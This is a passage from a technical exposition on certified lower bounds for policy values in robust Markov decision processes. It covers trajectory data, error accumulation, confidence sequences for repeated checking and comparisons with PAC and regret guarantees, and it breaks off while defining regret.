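When the set contains the true model, the lower bound follows without the lemma, since the minimum over the set is no higher than the value under that model. The lemma is useful because it requires only that the inequality between the updates hold for the one value function $\hat v^\pi$ that the agent ends up with, which is a weaker condition than containment. A later section uses this to build smaller sets.

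### Choosing the policy with the same data

An agent normally uses the same data to find a policy and to evaluate it. This can make most estimates unreliable, but the certificate remains valid because the theorem guarantees that, with probability $1-\delta$, the bound holds for every policy simultaneously, including one chosen using the data.

Schnitzer and colleagues state their version of the theorem for a single policy: for any policy, the robust value is a lower bound with probability at least $1-\delta$. Their proof shows that the bound holds for all policies at once, because whenever a single event, containment, occurs, no policy has too high a robust value. If the guarantee held only for each policy separately, different policies could fail on different datasets, and the policy chosen from a given dataset might always be one that fails on it. With ten states and four actions there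 are $4^{10}$, or about a million, policies that always take the same action in the same state. The agent can search through all of them, and the probability that any of their bounds fails is still at most $\delta$.

Planning in the empirical model has no such protection. Suppose an agent chooses once among ten actions, each of which succeeds with probability 0.5, after trying each one 20 times. Each action's observed success rate is right on average, but the agent picks the action with the highest observed rate, which averages 0.67. That rate exceeds 0.5 in 99.5 per cent of datasets, so the agent is almost certain to overestimate its chance of success. The agent is more likely to pick an action if chance has raised its estimate, and the effect grows with the number of actions. With $\delta = 0.05$ divided among ten actions, Hoeffding's half-width is 0.387. Subtracting it from the highest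 observed rate leaves 0.28 on average, and with probability at least 0.95 none of the ten lower limits is above 0.5.

Even without selection, a policy's value in the empirical model can be biased. Karabag and Topcu (2023), in *On the Sample Complexity of Vanilla Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this to the value being nonlinear in the transition probabilities. The courier who never checks the chain has an estimated value of $100/(0.1+0.09\,\hat p)$ euros, where $\hat p$ is the observed breakdown frequency. This curve bends upwards, so underestimating the breakdown probability raises the value by more than an equally large overestimate lowers it. If the true probability is 0.1, the estimate from twenty days is about 3 euros too high on average. The bias disappears as the data grow, and here it is much smaller than the random error.

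Petrik and Russell included the mean model in their simulations for comparison. In the simplest simulation, a single action leads to five states with values 1 to 5, and they drew 200 datasets of each size from a known distribution. The mean model came closest to the true value but gave no meaningful safety guarantee. This is expected, because an estimate with no margin will often be too high even when the agent has only one action.

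### Data from trajectories

The first step of the argument is the most likely to be false. The only assumption Petrik and Russell state about the dataset is that each recorded next state follows the true transition probabilities. Hoeffding's and Weissman's inequalities also require independent outcomes and a sample count that does not depend on those outcomes. Both conditions hold if the agent draws a planned number of next states for each pair from a simulator. In Petrik and Russell's experiments on full decision processes, every state had the same number of samples, so the problem did not arise.

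Most real records are trajectories, in which each transition starts in the state where the previous one ended, so how often a state-action pair occurs depends on earlier outcomes. Strehl and Littman illustrate the difficulty with three states and one action. State 1 always leads to state 2, state 2 leads to state 1 or state 3 with equal probability, and state 3 leads only to itself. A single move to state 3 ends the visits to state 2, so after $m$ visits the observed frequency of moving from state 2 to state 1 is either 1 or $(m-1)/m$. After ten visits it is at least 0.9, although the true probability is 0.5. In ten independent draws, a frequency that high would have a probability of about 1 per cent.

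The observed frequencies can therefore be biased. Karabag and Topcu consider a process that stays in a state with some probability and otherwise leaves it permanently for another. They find that the bias can be as large as 0.22 when the data consist of one path. For example, when the true probability of staying is 0.7, the average observed frequency is 0.48. In general, such a bias arises when the successors of a state differ in how likely they are to lead back to it.

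An interval around a biased frequency can still be valid, however. In Strehl and Littman's example, the probability that the agent reaches a tenth visit to state 2 is only 1 in 512. They prove that, for any fixed $m$, the probability of observing a particular sequence of $m$ outcomes at a state-action pair is at most the probability of that sequence in $m$ independent draws. The first probability can be lower only because the agent may not make $m$ visits. An upper limit on the chance of a misleading sequence in independent draws is therefore also an upper limit on the chance that the agent makes $m$ visits and sees a misleading sequence.

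The ordinary Hoeffding interval works very well in this example. If the path runs until it reaches state 3, the 95 per cent interval misses the true value of 0.5 only when state 2 has occurred at least twelve times, which has a probability of 1 in 2,048. At smaller counts the observed frequency may be far from 0.5, but the interval is wide enough to contain the true value.

A fixed-$n$ inequality is thus safe when the sample counts are planned, or when the agent chooses a number $m$ beforehand, uses only the first $m$ outcomes of each pair, and treats any pair with fewer as unobserved. Karabag and Topcu call the second approach wasteful, since it discards every extra sample and may leave many pairs without an estimate. They also mention using only the first outcome from each independent path, which removes the bias but leaves few samples and a high variance.

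The usual fix keeps all the data and makes the inequality hold at every possible count. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) gives a clear proof. We can imagine that every pair has an endless list of next states, drawn independently before the agent starts, and that the $n$th visit reveals the $n$th entry. Earlier events can affect when a visit happens, but not its position in the list. For each fixed $n$, the first $n$ entries are independent draws, so Weissman's bound applies to them. A union bound over all pairs and all counts up to the largest possible one then covers whichever count the agent ends up with. *Online Regret Bounds for Undiscounted Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2013) uses the same union bound over counts, and Strehl and Littman likewise allow for up to $m$ intervals at every pair.

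The repair widens the intervals. If the three-state, two-action example came from a record of 1,000 transitions, a state-action pair could have any count up to 1,000, and the logarithm in the half-width would rise from $\ln 720 = 6.58$ to $\ln 720{,}000 = 13.49$. At 100 observations, the half-width would grow from 0.181 to 0.260, and the lowest average next-state value would fall from 56.9 to 49.0. The single-trajectory error bound in *Markov Metrical Task Systems* (2026) has the same extra term, the logarithm of the trajectory's length. *Average-Reward Policy Identification from a Single Continuing Trajectory* (2026) doesn't need a largest count, because its share of the error budget for each count shrinks as the inverse square of the count, so the shares have a finite sum. This is an example of a confidence sequence, which the next section covers.

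Other proofs avoid the list of imagined draws. *Off-policy evaluation for MDPs with unknown structure* (2015) rejects Weissman's inequality for samples within a trajectory and uses a martingale instead. A martingale is a sequence of random quantities whose expected next value, given the past, equals the current value. The running total of a pair's deviations from the true probability has this property, because each new outcome follows the true distribution whatever came before. Karabag and Topcu use a version of Weissman's bound generalised to random stopping times.

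Some work does not address this issue. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022) splits each trajectory into independent experiments, citing the Markov property and Strehl and Littman's appendix. Schnitzer and colleagues also allow trajectories as data, but they treat each count as coming from a fixed number of independent trials and divide the error budget only among transitions. This is correct when the counts are planned. The result in Strehl and Littman's appendix holds for a count fixed in advance, so a proof for trajectories needs either a further division of the budget or a different inequality. The true failure probability may still be below $\delta$, as it was in the three-state example, but the theorem as proved does not establish this.

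None of these repairs helps if the transition probabilities change, because then there is no single true distribution for the set to contain. A later section covers that case.

### How errors build up over time

The adversary's change to one average next-state value may look small, but it recurs at every step. Take a state that pays a reward of 1 per step and, in the empirical model, always leads back to itself. There is also an absorbing state, one that the agent can never leave, which pays nothing. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the first state is worth $1/(1-0.95) = 20$. If the $L_1$ radius is 0.1, the adversary can move 0.05 of probability to the absorbing state at each step, and the value becomes

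$$\frac{1}{1-0.95\,(1-0.05)} = \frac{1}{0.0975} \approx 10.3.$$

A 5 per cent error in one transition distribution thus removes almost half of the certificate. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, use this pair of models to show that no example can be worse. They consider two models with the same rewards, between 0 and 1, whose next-state distributions differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in $L_1$ distance. For any policy, its values in the two models differ by at most

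$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon/2)}.$$

The proof tracks the overlap between the two distributions over states, which is the probability they share. At least a fraction $1-\varepsilon/2$ of the overlap remains at each step, so after $t$ steps it is at least $(1-\varepsilon/2)^t$. In the example, this value falls below one half after 14 steps. Rewards earned in the overlap are the same in both models, so only rewards earned outside it can differ.

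The older simulation lemma, from Kearns and Singh's work on exploration, bounds the difference by $\gamma\varepsilon/(2(1-\gamma)^2)$. In the example this is 19, which would allow the value to fall to 1. The standard proof adds an error of $\varepsilon/2$ at every step, even to probability that is already misplaced, so after 20 steps of the example it counts all the probability as misplaced. Lobel and Parr show that the older bound is the best linear approximation for very small errors, so it becomes loose when $\varepsilon$ is large compared with $1-\gamma$.

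The loss depends strongly on the discount factor. With the radius fixed at 0.1, the example gives:

| Discount factor | Value in the empirical model | Certificate | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.9 | 69% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 10.3 | 51% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 16.8 | 17% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 19.6 | 2% |

If the adversary can end the good state with probability 0.05 at every step, the state lasts 20 steps on average. Discounting can only reduce the agent's total reward over that time, so the certificate stays below 20 however close the discount factor is to 1.

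Even a radius of 0.1 takes a lot of data. For a problem with 10 states, 4 actions and $\delta = 0.05$, Weissman's bound with planned counts requires

$$n = \frac{2}{0.1^2}\,\ln\frac{(2^{10}-2)\times 40}{0.05} \approx 2{,}720$$

samples for each state-action pair, or about 109,000 in all. If the data come from trajectories, the union over possible counts raises this to roughly 5,200 per pair. Karabag and Topcu's sufficient condition for random counts would require more than 600,000, so the choice of proof can matter more than the dependence between the samples. To keep 90 per cent of the value in the example with $\gamma = 0.95$, the radius would have to shrink to about 0.012, which takes some 199,000 samples per pair even with planned counts.

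The gap between the certificate and the true return can be larger than these figures suggest. If the set contains the true model, that model is within the radius of the empirical one, but it may be on the opposite side from the worst model, so the two may be twice the radius apart. For a radius of 0.1 and $\gamma = 0.95$, Lobel and Parr's formula limits the resulting shortfall to 13.1 on a scale from 0 to 20.

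### What the certificate leaves open

A certificate is a lower bound on one policy's expected return, so any single run may still earn less. It doesn't compare that policy with others, so a policy certified at 10 may be the best available, or another may earn 20. The courier's robust value of 900 euros for checking every morning was exactly right, but never checking was worth 17 euros more if the true breakdown probability was 0.1. How close a robust policy comes to the best one depends on which states and actions the data cover, as a later section explains.

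A lower bound can be correct with high probability and still be uninformative. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, zero is a correct lower bound for every policy and needs no data. Bounds from small datasets are often close to zero. Petrik and Russel illustrate their sets with a state-action pair observed ten times, leading to three next states 3, 2 and 5 times, at a confidence level of 90 per cent. Weissman's radius is then 1.02, so the adversary can move 0.51 of probability. If only the third state has any value, the adversary can remove that state's entire frequency of 0.5, and the lower bound on the average next-state value is zero. In their slides on the same work, *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, they describe a 90 per cent set from a concentration inequality as "too conservative to be practical".

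The probability $1-\delta$ in Theorem 3.2 is frequentist. As with a confidence interval, it is not the probability that the certificate is correct for the dataset at hand, and the two can differ greatly.

Suppose a courier company owns good bicycles, which break down with probability 0.02 a day, and bad ones, which break down with probability 0.5 a day. A courier rides one bicycle for five days, and the company computes a one-sided 95 per cent Clopper–Pearson upper limit on its daily breakdown probability. The limit is 0.45 if there are no breakdowns and above 0.5 if there are any. It is therefore always correct for a good bicycle, and it is too low for a bad one only when the bicycle goes five days without a breakdown, which happens once in 32 attempts. The limit fails at most about 3 per cent of the time for either kind, within the 5 per cent that the frequentist guarantee allows.

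Suppose that 90 per cent of the company's bicycles are bad. By Bayes' rule, a bicycle with five clean days is bad with probability 0.24. The limit of 0.45 is therefore wrong for almost a quarter of the bicycles with a clean record, but for fewer than 3 per cent of all bicycles. If the company stops the daily checks only on bicycles with a clean record, the relevant error rate is 24 per cent. The same problem can arise when an organisation deploys a policy only if its certificate is high. The theorem accounts for choosing among policies on one dataset, but it does not bound the failure rate among the datasets that happen to look good.

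A Bayesian guarantee addresses this because it is conditional on the dataset. Petrik and Russell's Theorem 3.3 states that if each pair's set contains its true distribution with posterior probability at least $1-\delta/(SA)$, then with posterior probability at least $1-\delta$ the robust values are lower bounds for all policies. Only the first two steps of the argument change, since the others do not involve probability. The guarantee requires a prior distribution over transition models. If half of the company's bicycles were bad instead of 90 per cent, the probability that one with a clean record is bad would be 0.03 instead of 0.24. A company that wrongly assumed an even split would think its limit about as reliable as the frequentist level suggests, but it would be wrong about the bicycles it stopped checking seven times as often as it expected.

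## How the set may shrink as data accumulate

The sets built from Hoeffding's and Weissman's inequalities have a radius proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of observations of the state-action pair. In the example with three next states worth 0, 50 and 100, the lowest average next-state value was 56.9 after 100 observations. If the observed frequencies stay at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, it rises to 65.9 after 400 observations and 73.2 after 10,000, approaching the average under those frequencies, which is 75.

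### Convergence to the best policy

Ramani and Ghate (2022) proved in *Robust Markov Decision Processes with Data-Driven, Distance-Based Ambiguity Sets* that a robust agent with enough data finds the best policy. They assume finitely many states and actions and $N$ independent observations of every state-action pair. The uncertainty set for each pair contains all distributions within a radius $\varepsilon_N$ of the observed frequencies. If $\varepsilon_N$ goes to zero as $N$ grows, then with probability 1 the best robust value converges to the best achievable return in the true process, and the robust policy is optimal in the true process from some sample size onwards.

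The observed frequencies converge to the true transition probabilities, so every distribution in a shrinking ball around them does too. A policy's return changes continuously with these probabilities, so its robust value converges to its true return. The result about policies follows because only finitely many policies always take the same action in the same state. Each suboptimal one falls short of the best by a fixed amount, and the agent stops choosing it once the errors in the robust values are smaller than that amount.

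The theorem needs a distance under which close distributions have similar probabilities. Ramani (2023), in a dissertation with the same title, gives an artificial distance that lacks this property. It is zero whenever two distributions have rational entries in the same positions. Observed frequencies are always rational, so a ball of any radius around them contains every distribution with rational entries. In Ramani's example, the robust value therefore stays at 0 although the true optimum is 1. The $L_1$ distance, relative entropy and the other usual choices have the required property.

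However, the theorem does not require the set to contain the true model. It holds even if the radius is zero at every sample size, which leaves only the empirical model in the set. Convergence therefore does not show that a certificate computed at a given sample size is correct. To show that, Ramani adds a concentration inequality at that sample size. A radius proportional to $1/\sqrt N$ with a large enough constant meets the conditions of both the theorem and the inequality.

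The agent also can't use the theorem to determine when it has enough data. The courier should stop checking the chain if the breakdown probability is below about 0.123. If the true probability is 0.1 and the observed frequency stays at 0.1, the upper end of the 95 per cent Hoeffding interval falls below 0.123 only after about 3,350 days without a check, so the robust policy is to keep checking for more than nine years.

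Ramani also bounds the error at a finite sample size. For rewards between $-C$ and $C$ and an $L_1$ radius $\varepsilon$, if the set contains the true model, the best robust value is within $2C\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ of the best true return. The bound shrinks at the right rate, but its constant is large because the proof uses a form of the older simulation lemma. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is below 20, the largest possible return, only when the radius is below 0.025.

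### Why repeated checks break the guarantee

The lower bound holds for a sample size fixed in advance. In practice, an agent often collects some data, computes its set and certificate, and collects more if the result is not good enough. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop as the standard method in its field. A program samples the process, infers an interval for every transition probability, and solves the resulting robust problem for lower and upper bounds on the value. It stops once the bounds are close enough.

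Each time the agent recomputes an interval from more data, the chance that at least one interval has missed the true probability grows. If an interval misses exactly 5 per cent of the time at any one sample size, and the agent computes it after 100 and again after 200 observations, at least one of the two misses about 8 per cent of the time. With ten evenly spaced checks, at least one misses about 19 per cent of the time. The stopping rule determines which interval the agent reports, and that interval's error rate rises above 5 per cent if the rule favours intervals that miss.

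Stopping when a single Hoeffding interval is narrow enough is harmless, because the half-width depends only on $n$ and the agent could have calculated the stopping point before it began. Clopper–Pearson intervals, however, are narrower when the observed frequency is near 0 or 1, so an agent that waits for a narrow one is more likely to stop when chance has pushed the frequency towards an end. Kueffner and colleagues cite a 2010 analysis showing that this procedure misses its stated confidence level for some settings. A bound on a policy's value also depends on the outcomes, even if all the underlying intervals are Hoeffding's, because it combines several estimated probabilities.

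A two-step example adapted from Kueffner and colleagues shows that an agent that stops once its interval is narrow enough can be wrong every time it stops. The only action in the starting state leads to a middle state with unknown probability $p$, and otherwise to a dead end. The only action in the middle state always leads to the goal, but the agent does not know this. The chance of reaching the goal is therefore $p$. Suppose the agent ends almost every run after one step, so that its interval for the second step still extends from 0 to 1. If the upper limit for the first step is $U$, the interval for the chance of success extends from 0 to $U$. If the agent stops when this interval is narrower than a chosen width, and that width happens to equal $p$, it stops only when $U$ is below $p$. The interval then excludes the true value.

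The law of the iterated logarithm implies that the agent does stop. Under this law, the gap between a fair coin's observed frequency and one half comes close to $\sqrt{\ln\ln n/(2n)}$ infinitely often. Hoeffding's half-width is $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$. Since $\ln\ln n$ eventually exceeds any constant, the gap must at some point exceed the half-width. Kueffner and colleagues extend this result to every fixed-sample interval that contains the observed frequency and shrinks at the usual rate. If $\delta$ is small enough, there is a transition probability that the interval is certain to miss at some sample size.

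The theorem concerns infinite sequences, and the danger is much smaller at practical sample sizes. With $\delta = 0.05$, $\ln\ln n$ exceeds $\ln 40$ only when $n$ passes $e^{40}$, or about $2\times 10^{17}$. But chance misses occur much earlier. If an agent tosses a fair coin and recomputes the 95 per cent Hoeffding interval after every toss from the 100th to the 100,000th, the interval excludes the true probability of one half at some point in roughly 15 per cent of cases.

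Kueffner and colleagues find this flaw in most earlier work on the problem. They list six papers that reuse the full error budget at every check, including *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, and conclude that the papers' correctness proofs are invalid. However, they could not find a case in which the existing Hoeffding-based programs reliably fail, and they attribute this to how conservative Hoeffding's inequality is.

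A guarantee has to hold whenever the agent stops. Kueffner and colleagues prove that an interval is valid under every possible stopping rule only if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is correct at all sample sizes at once. The reason is that the possible rules include "stop when the interval misses $p$". An agent could not normally follow this rule without knowing $p$, but a guarantee for every rule has to cover it, and in the two-step example an ordinary precision target amounted to the same rule.

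### Spending the error budget over time

The simplest remedy is another union bound. The agent fixes in advance the sample sizes at which it will compute intervals, and allows the $i$th computation a failure probability of $\delta_i$, where $\sum_i \delta_i \le \delta$. Between computations, the agent keeps either its latest interval or the intersection of all its intervals so far.

There are infinitely many possible checks, so the shares must decrease. With squared spending, the $i$th check receives $6\delta/(\pi^2 i^2)$. These shares sum to $\delta$, and the first check receives 61 per cent of the budget and the second 15 per cent. The 100th check receives 1/16,449 of the budget, but the interval's width depends on this share only through its logarithm. In the example with three next states, $\ln 720 = 6.58$ becomes $6.58 + \ln 16{,}449 = 16.29$, so the interval is 1.57 times as wide as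 one for a single preset check.

Repeated checking widens a set by a smaller proportion when the set bounds the whole distribution and there are many states. With 50 states, two actions and 100 observations, Weissman's radius is 0.92 for a preset count and 1.02 at the 100th check. The number of states already accounts for most of the logarithm in that bound, so the extra 9.7 for repeated checking adds little to it.

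Ashok and colleagues, whose paper is the only earlier one that Kueffner and colleagues find to divide the budget over time, halve the share at every check, to $\delta/2$, $\delta/4$, $\delta/8$ and so on. The logarithm then grows by $\ln 2$ with each check, in proportion to $i$ and not to $\ln i$. If the checks are evenly spaced, the number of observations also grows in proportion to $i$. The two cancel inside the square root, and the interval stops shrinking. In the three-state example with a check after every 100 observations, the half-width is

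$$\sqrt{\frac{6.58 + 0.69\,i}{200\,i}},$$

which never falls below 0.059. The worst-case average therefore stays below 69.1, however much data the agent collects.

In their experiments, Ashok and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations between checks. A transition's half-width can never fall below 0.006 if every simulation samples that transition once, or below 0.06 if only one simulation in a hundred does. They prove that some schedule lets their algorithm reach any desired precision, but the schedule in their proof needs an infeasible number of simulations.

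Kueffner and colleagues derive that, with squared spending, the width shrinks like $\sqrt{\ln n/n}$ if checks are evenly spaced. If each check comes at twice the sample size of the previous one, the width shrinks like $\sqrt{\ln\ln n/n}$, because the agent makes only about $\log_2 n$ checks. In the example, a doubling schedule that starts at 100 observations reaches 102,400 on the 11th check, where the interval is 1.34 times as wide as one for a preset count. With a check every 100 observations, it would be 1.78 times as wide. But on the doubling schedule, an agent that just misses its target at 51,200 observations has to collect another 51,200 before its next check.

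### Building a confidence sequence

The union bound is loose because it ignores the overlap between the checks' errors. An interval after 1,001 observations uses almost the same data as one after 1,000, so when one misses the true value, the other usually does too. A confidence sequence takes advantage of this overlap. It gives an interval after every observation, and with probability at least $1-\delta$ all of them contain the true value. Darling and Robbins introduced the idea in 1967.

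One way to build such a sequence is to test every candidate value $q$ for the unknown transition probability and keep those that the data have not ruled out. Before each observation, the agent uses the earlier data to forecast the transition's probability. Afterwards, it divides the forecast probability of the outcome by that outcome's probability under $q$. The product of these ratios over the first $n$ observations is a likelihood ratio, $M_n(q)$. It starts at 1 and grows if the forecasts assign the outcomes higher probability than $q$ does.

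Now suppose that $q$ is the true probability and the next forecast is $u$. With probability $q$ the transition happens and $M_n$ is multiplied by $u/q$. Otherwise it is multiplied by $(1-u)/(1-q)$. The expected factor is

$$q\cdot\frac{u}{q} + (1-q)\cdot\frac{1-u}{1-q} = u + (1-u) = 1.$$

At the true value, $M_n$ is therefore a martingale with mean 1, whatever forecasts the agent makes, as long as it fixes each one before seeing the outcome. If a forecast could use the outcome, the expected factor could exceed 1.

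By Ville's inequality, a non-negative martingale $M_n$ that starts at 1 has probability at most $\delta$ of ever reaching $1/\delta$. The proof stops the martingale when it first reaches $1/\delta$ or after a fixed number of observations, whichever comes first. The mean of the stopped value is still 1. Since this value is never negative, and is at least $1/\delta$ whenever the martingale has reached the threshold, the probability of reaching the threshold is at most $\delta$. This bound is the same for any fixed number of observations, so it also holds for an endless sequence.

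After $n$ observations, the confidence set contains every $q$ for which $M_n(q)$ is at most $1/\delta$. The agent excludes the true probability only if the martingale for that value exceeds $1/\delta$. The probability that this ever happens is at most $\delta$, so no union bound over time is necessary. Kueffner and colleagues show that the set is always an interval, whose endpoints a computer can find by bisection.

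The forecasts affect the width of the interval but not its validity. One simple choice, which corresponds to the uniform prior in one of their tests, is $(k+1)/(n+2)$ after $k$ occurrences in $n$ observations. This forecast is never exactly 0 or 1. If it were, a single contrary outcome would set $M_n(q)$ to zero for every $q$ permanently, and the agent could never exclude anything again. With this choice the product simplifies to

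$$M_n(q) = \frac{1}{(n+1)\,b_n(q)}, \qquad b_n(q) = \binom{n}{k} q^k (1-q)^{n-k},$$

where $b_n(q)$ is the probability of exactly $k$ occurrences if $q$ is correct. The agent keeps $q$ as long as this probability is at least $\delta/(n+1)$.

Suppose the courier checks the records every evening to learn whether the breakdown probability could be 0.3, and sees no breakdowns. With $\delta = 0.05$, the sequence excludes 0.3 after 17 days. A Clopper–Pearson interval would exclude it after 11, but only if the courier had chosen that number of days beforehand.

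For the next state that occurred 10 times in 100, with an error share of $0.05/18$, the sequence gives an interval from 0.020 to 0.265. For a preset count, the Clopper–Pearson interval was 0.032 to 0.220 and Hoeffding's was 0 to 0.281. The sequence's interval is narrower than Hoeffding's here, even though it is valid at every sample size and Hoeffding's is valid at only one. If the observed breakdown frequency stays at 0.1, the sequence excludes all breakdown probabilities above 0.123 after about 2,700 days, even if the courier checks the data every day. A Hoeffding interval for a preset number of days takes 3,350 days to do the same.

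Other confidence sequences have explicit formulas. *Tightening Exploration in Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses one that averages a family of martingales. In its most general form, this bound replaces $\ln(2/\delta)$ in Hoeffding's half-width with $(1+1/n)\ln(2\sqrt{n+1}/\delta)$. The following table gives the half-widths in the three-state example. For the two spending rules, the agent checks after every 100 observations.

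| Observations | One preset count | Squared spending | Halving | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.181 | 0.188 | 0.191 | 0.212 |
| 1,000 | 0.057 | 0.076 | 0.082 | 0.071 |
| 10,000 | 0.018 | 0.029 | 0.062 | 0.024 |
| 100,000 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.059 | 0.008 |

The sequence is wider at the first check because it must also be correct at every earlier and later observation. By 1,000 observations, it is narrower than the sets from either spending rule.

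*Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) applies the same averaging method to Weissman's bound, which gives an $L_1$ ball that is valid at all sample sizes. In the three-state example, its radius at 100 observations is 0.42, compared with 0.36 when the ball only has to be valid at a sample size fixed in advance. *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* (2024) bounds the relative entropy at all sample sizes and converts the result into an $L_1$ radius, which is 0.54 in this example. With 50 states and two actions, the two radii are 0.95 and 1.49. The choice of proof method can therefore affect the radius more than requiring validity at every sample size does.

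The law of the iterated logarithm implies that no confidence sequence can shrink faster than $\sqrt{\ln\ln n/n}$, because the observed frequency itself deviates from the true probability by that much. A technique called stitching attains this rate. It divides the possible sample sizes into blocks, each longer than the last by a fixed factor, uses a martingale bound to cover every sample size within a block, and splits the allowed error probability among the blocks. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (2017) uses blocks that double in length to derive an $L_1$ bound for whole distributions.

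For a complete decision process, Kueffner and colleagues divide the error budget among the state-action pairs and run a separate sequence for each pair. This also resolves the difficulty with trajectories, because a sequence that is correct at every count is correct at whatever count the agent reaches. The agent can choose actions based on everything it has seen, recompute its policy after each step, and stop as soon as the certificate is high enough.

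### How many samples the sequences need

Kueffner and colleagues compared 20 methods on standard benchmark problems, including models of communication protocols and a Mars rover, in 320 combinations of problem and method. Each method had to estimate, to a given precision and with 90 or 99 per cent confidence, the highest probability of reaching a goal. They ran each combination ten times, for up to 120 seconds each, and averaged the number of samples. They gave every method the set of possible next states.

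Each method's score was the geometric mean, across problems, of its sample count divided by that of the best method on the same problem. A method that was the best on every problem would score 1, and a method with a score of 4 typically needed four times as many samples as the best one. A run that exceeded the time limit counted as twice the worst result.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Value test (martingale for the whole distribution) | 1.3 |
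| Martingale for each transition, uniform prior | 1.5 |
| Stitched Hoeffding sequence | about 2.2 |
| Hoeffding with squared spending, valid at every sample | 3.3 |
| Hoeffding with squared spending, in separate phases | 6.8 |
| Hoeffding with halved shares, in separate phases | 22 |
| Corrected version of the 2019 algorithm | 50 |

The value test extends the likelihood ratio to all next states of a state-action pair together and bounds the average next-state value directly. Its score is 1.1 without the one problem on which it exceeded the time limit. The last row shows the algorithm of Ashok and colleagues, which Kueffner and colleagues had to reimplement because the original program did not divide the error budget as the paper prescribed.

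The score of 50 is relative to the best method on each problem, and no single method was always the best. The 2019 algorithm needed about 38 times as many samples as the value test alone. Confidence sequences account for only part of this difference. The methods that work in separate phases collect a batch of simulations, compute all the intervals, solve the problem and start again. Replacing halved shares with squared spending and changing the schedule of checks reduces the score from 22 to 6.8. Updating the intervals and the plan after every sample, with the same Hoeffding bound and spending rule, reduces it to 3.3. Stitching then reduces it by about a third.

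A valid confidence sequence can also perform badly. One that builds a Hoeffding-type bound from a series of bets scored 11, worse than every phase-based method with squared spending. The scores measure how efficiently each method reached a required precision, which ranged from 0.05 to 0.9 across problems. Some of these targets were easy, since an interval of width 0.9 for a probability excludes very little.

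In a separate test on single distributions with 2 to 50 next states, Kueffner and colleagues compared each method with a Clopper–Pearson interval that uses the whole error budget at one sample size. The value test was always among the most precise methods and sometimes more precise than the Clopper–Pearson interval. In those cases, it lost less precision by being valid at every sample size than it gained by not estimating each probability separately.

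### Intervals that shrink faster but lose containment

*Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* proposes intervals that shrink much faster than any confidence sequence. The method starts with a prior interval for each transition probability and gives it a strength, which is the number of earlier observations it is assumed to be based on. The strength is itself a range, such as 5 to 10. To update an end of the interval, the agent takes a weighted average of its old value and the new frequency. The agent weights the old value by the top of the strength range if the new frequencies lie within the old intervals, and by the bottom if they don't, so that conflicting data move the interval further. It then adds the number of new observations to both ends of the strength range.

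In the experiments, the prior intervals extended from 0.0001 to 0.9999, with a strength of 5 to 10. If a transition then happens 10 times in 100 observations, the new interval is 0.091 to 0.182. After $n$ observations, the interval's width is about $10/(n+10)$, which shrinks like $1/n$, while the typical error of an observed frequency shrinks only like $1/\sqrt n$. The interval therefore becomes less likely to contain the true probability as data accumulate. If that probability is 0.1 and the data arrive in one batch, the interval contains it in 58 per cent of datasets with 100 observations and in about 12 per cent of datasets with 10,000. The intervals still converge to the true probability, so convergence does not guarantee that they contain it.

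The narrow intervals worked well in experiments on six problems, including a betting game and a chain of 30 states, with each experiment repeated 100 times. On every problem, the agent with these intervals was the first to find an optimal policy. Its robust value was usually below the policy's true performance, whereas point estimates often overestimated it. The comparison with Hoeffding intervals is hard to interpret because the paper's formula divides the half-width by the number of transitions, when it should divide the error probability. If the code did the same, those intervals were also too narrow for their stated guarantee.

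The method can also recover when the transition probabilities change. Suppose that after the 100 observations above, the transition happens 50 times in the next 100. The interval moves to between 0.290 and 0.337, close to the overall frequency of 0.3, because the earlier data now carry a strength of more than 100. If the agent caps the strength at 20 to 30 to adapt faster, the interval moves to between 0.432 and 0.447. In an experiment on the chain problem, the transition probabilities were swapped partway through, and only the agent with these intervals found the optimal policy both before and after the change. But if the new probability is 0.5, neither interval contains it, so a robust value computed from either one is an estimate, not a guarantee.

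## How this differs from PAC and regret guarantees

A robust agent works with existing data. Much of reinforcement learning theory is about an agent that gathers its own data while it acts. PAC guarantees bound how long that agent takes to behave well, and regret guarantees bound how much reward it loses while learning. Proofs in both settings use the same concentration inequalities and often the same uncertainty sets. But the guarantees concern different quantities, so an agent can satisfy one while badly failing another.

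### Four guarantees

A certificate is a lower bound on a single policy's true return that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. Its definition does not involve any other policy. Petrik and Russell call this bound a safe return estimate.

A PAC guarantee compares the policy that an algorithm returns with the best one. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from Valiant's theory of learning to classify. In the definition given by Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, the algorithm runs for a number of episodes $N(\varepsilon,\delta)$ and then returns a policy $\hat\pi$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

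$$\max_\pi R(\pi,P^*) - R(\hat\pi,P^*) \le \varepsilon,$$

where $P^*$ is the true transition model. An episode is a run of fixed length, after which the environment resets to a starting state.

A PAC-MDP guarantee applies to an agent that never stops to return a policy. Strehl and Littman, following earlier work by Kakade, count the time steps $t$ at which the agent's expected future return from its current state $s_t$ is more than $\varepsilon$ below the best possible from that state. With probability at least $1-\delta$, this count must be at most a polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and $1/(1-\gamma)$. The guarantee limits the number of poor steps but not when they happen. No guarantee could limit their timing in general, because an agent may take arbitrarily long to reach some part of the environment and will then make mistakes there.

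Regret measures the total reward lost while learning. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, define it after $T$ steps as

$$T\rho^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t,$$

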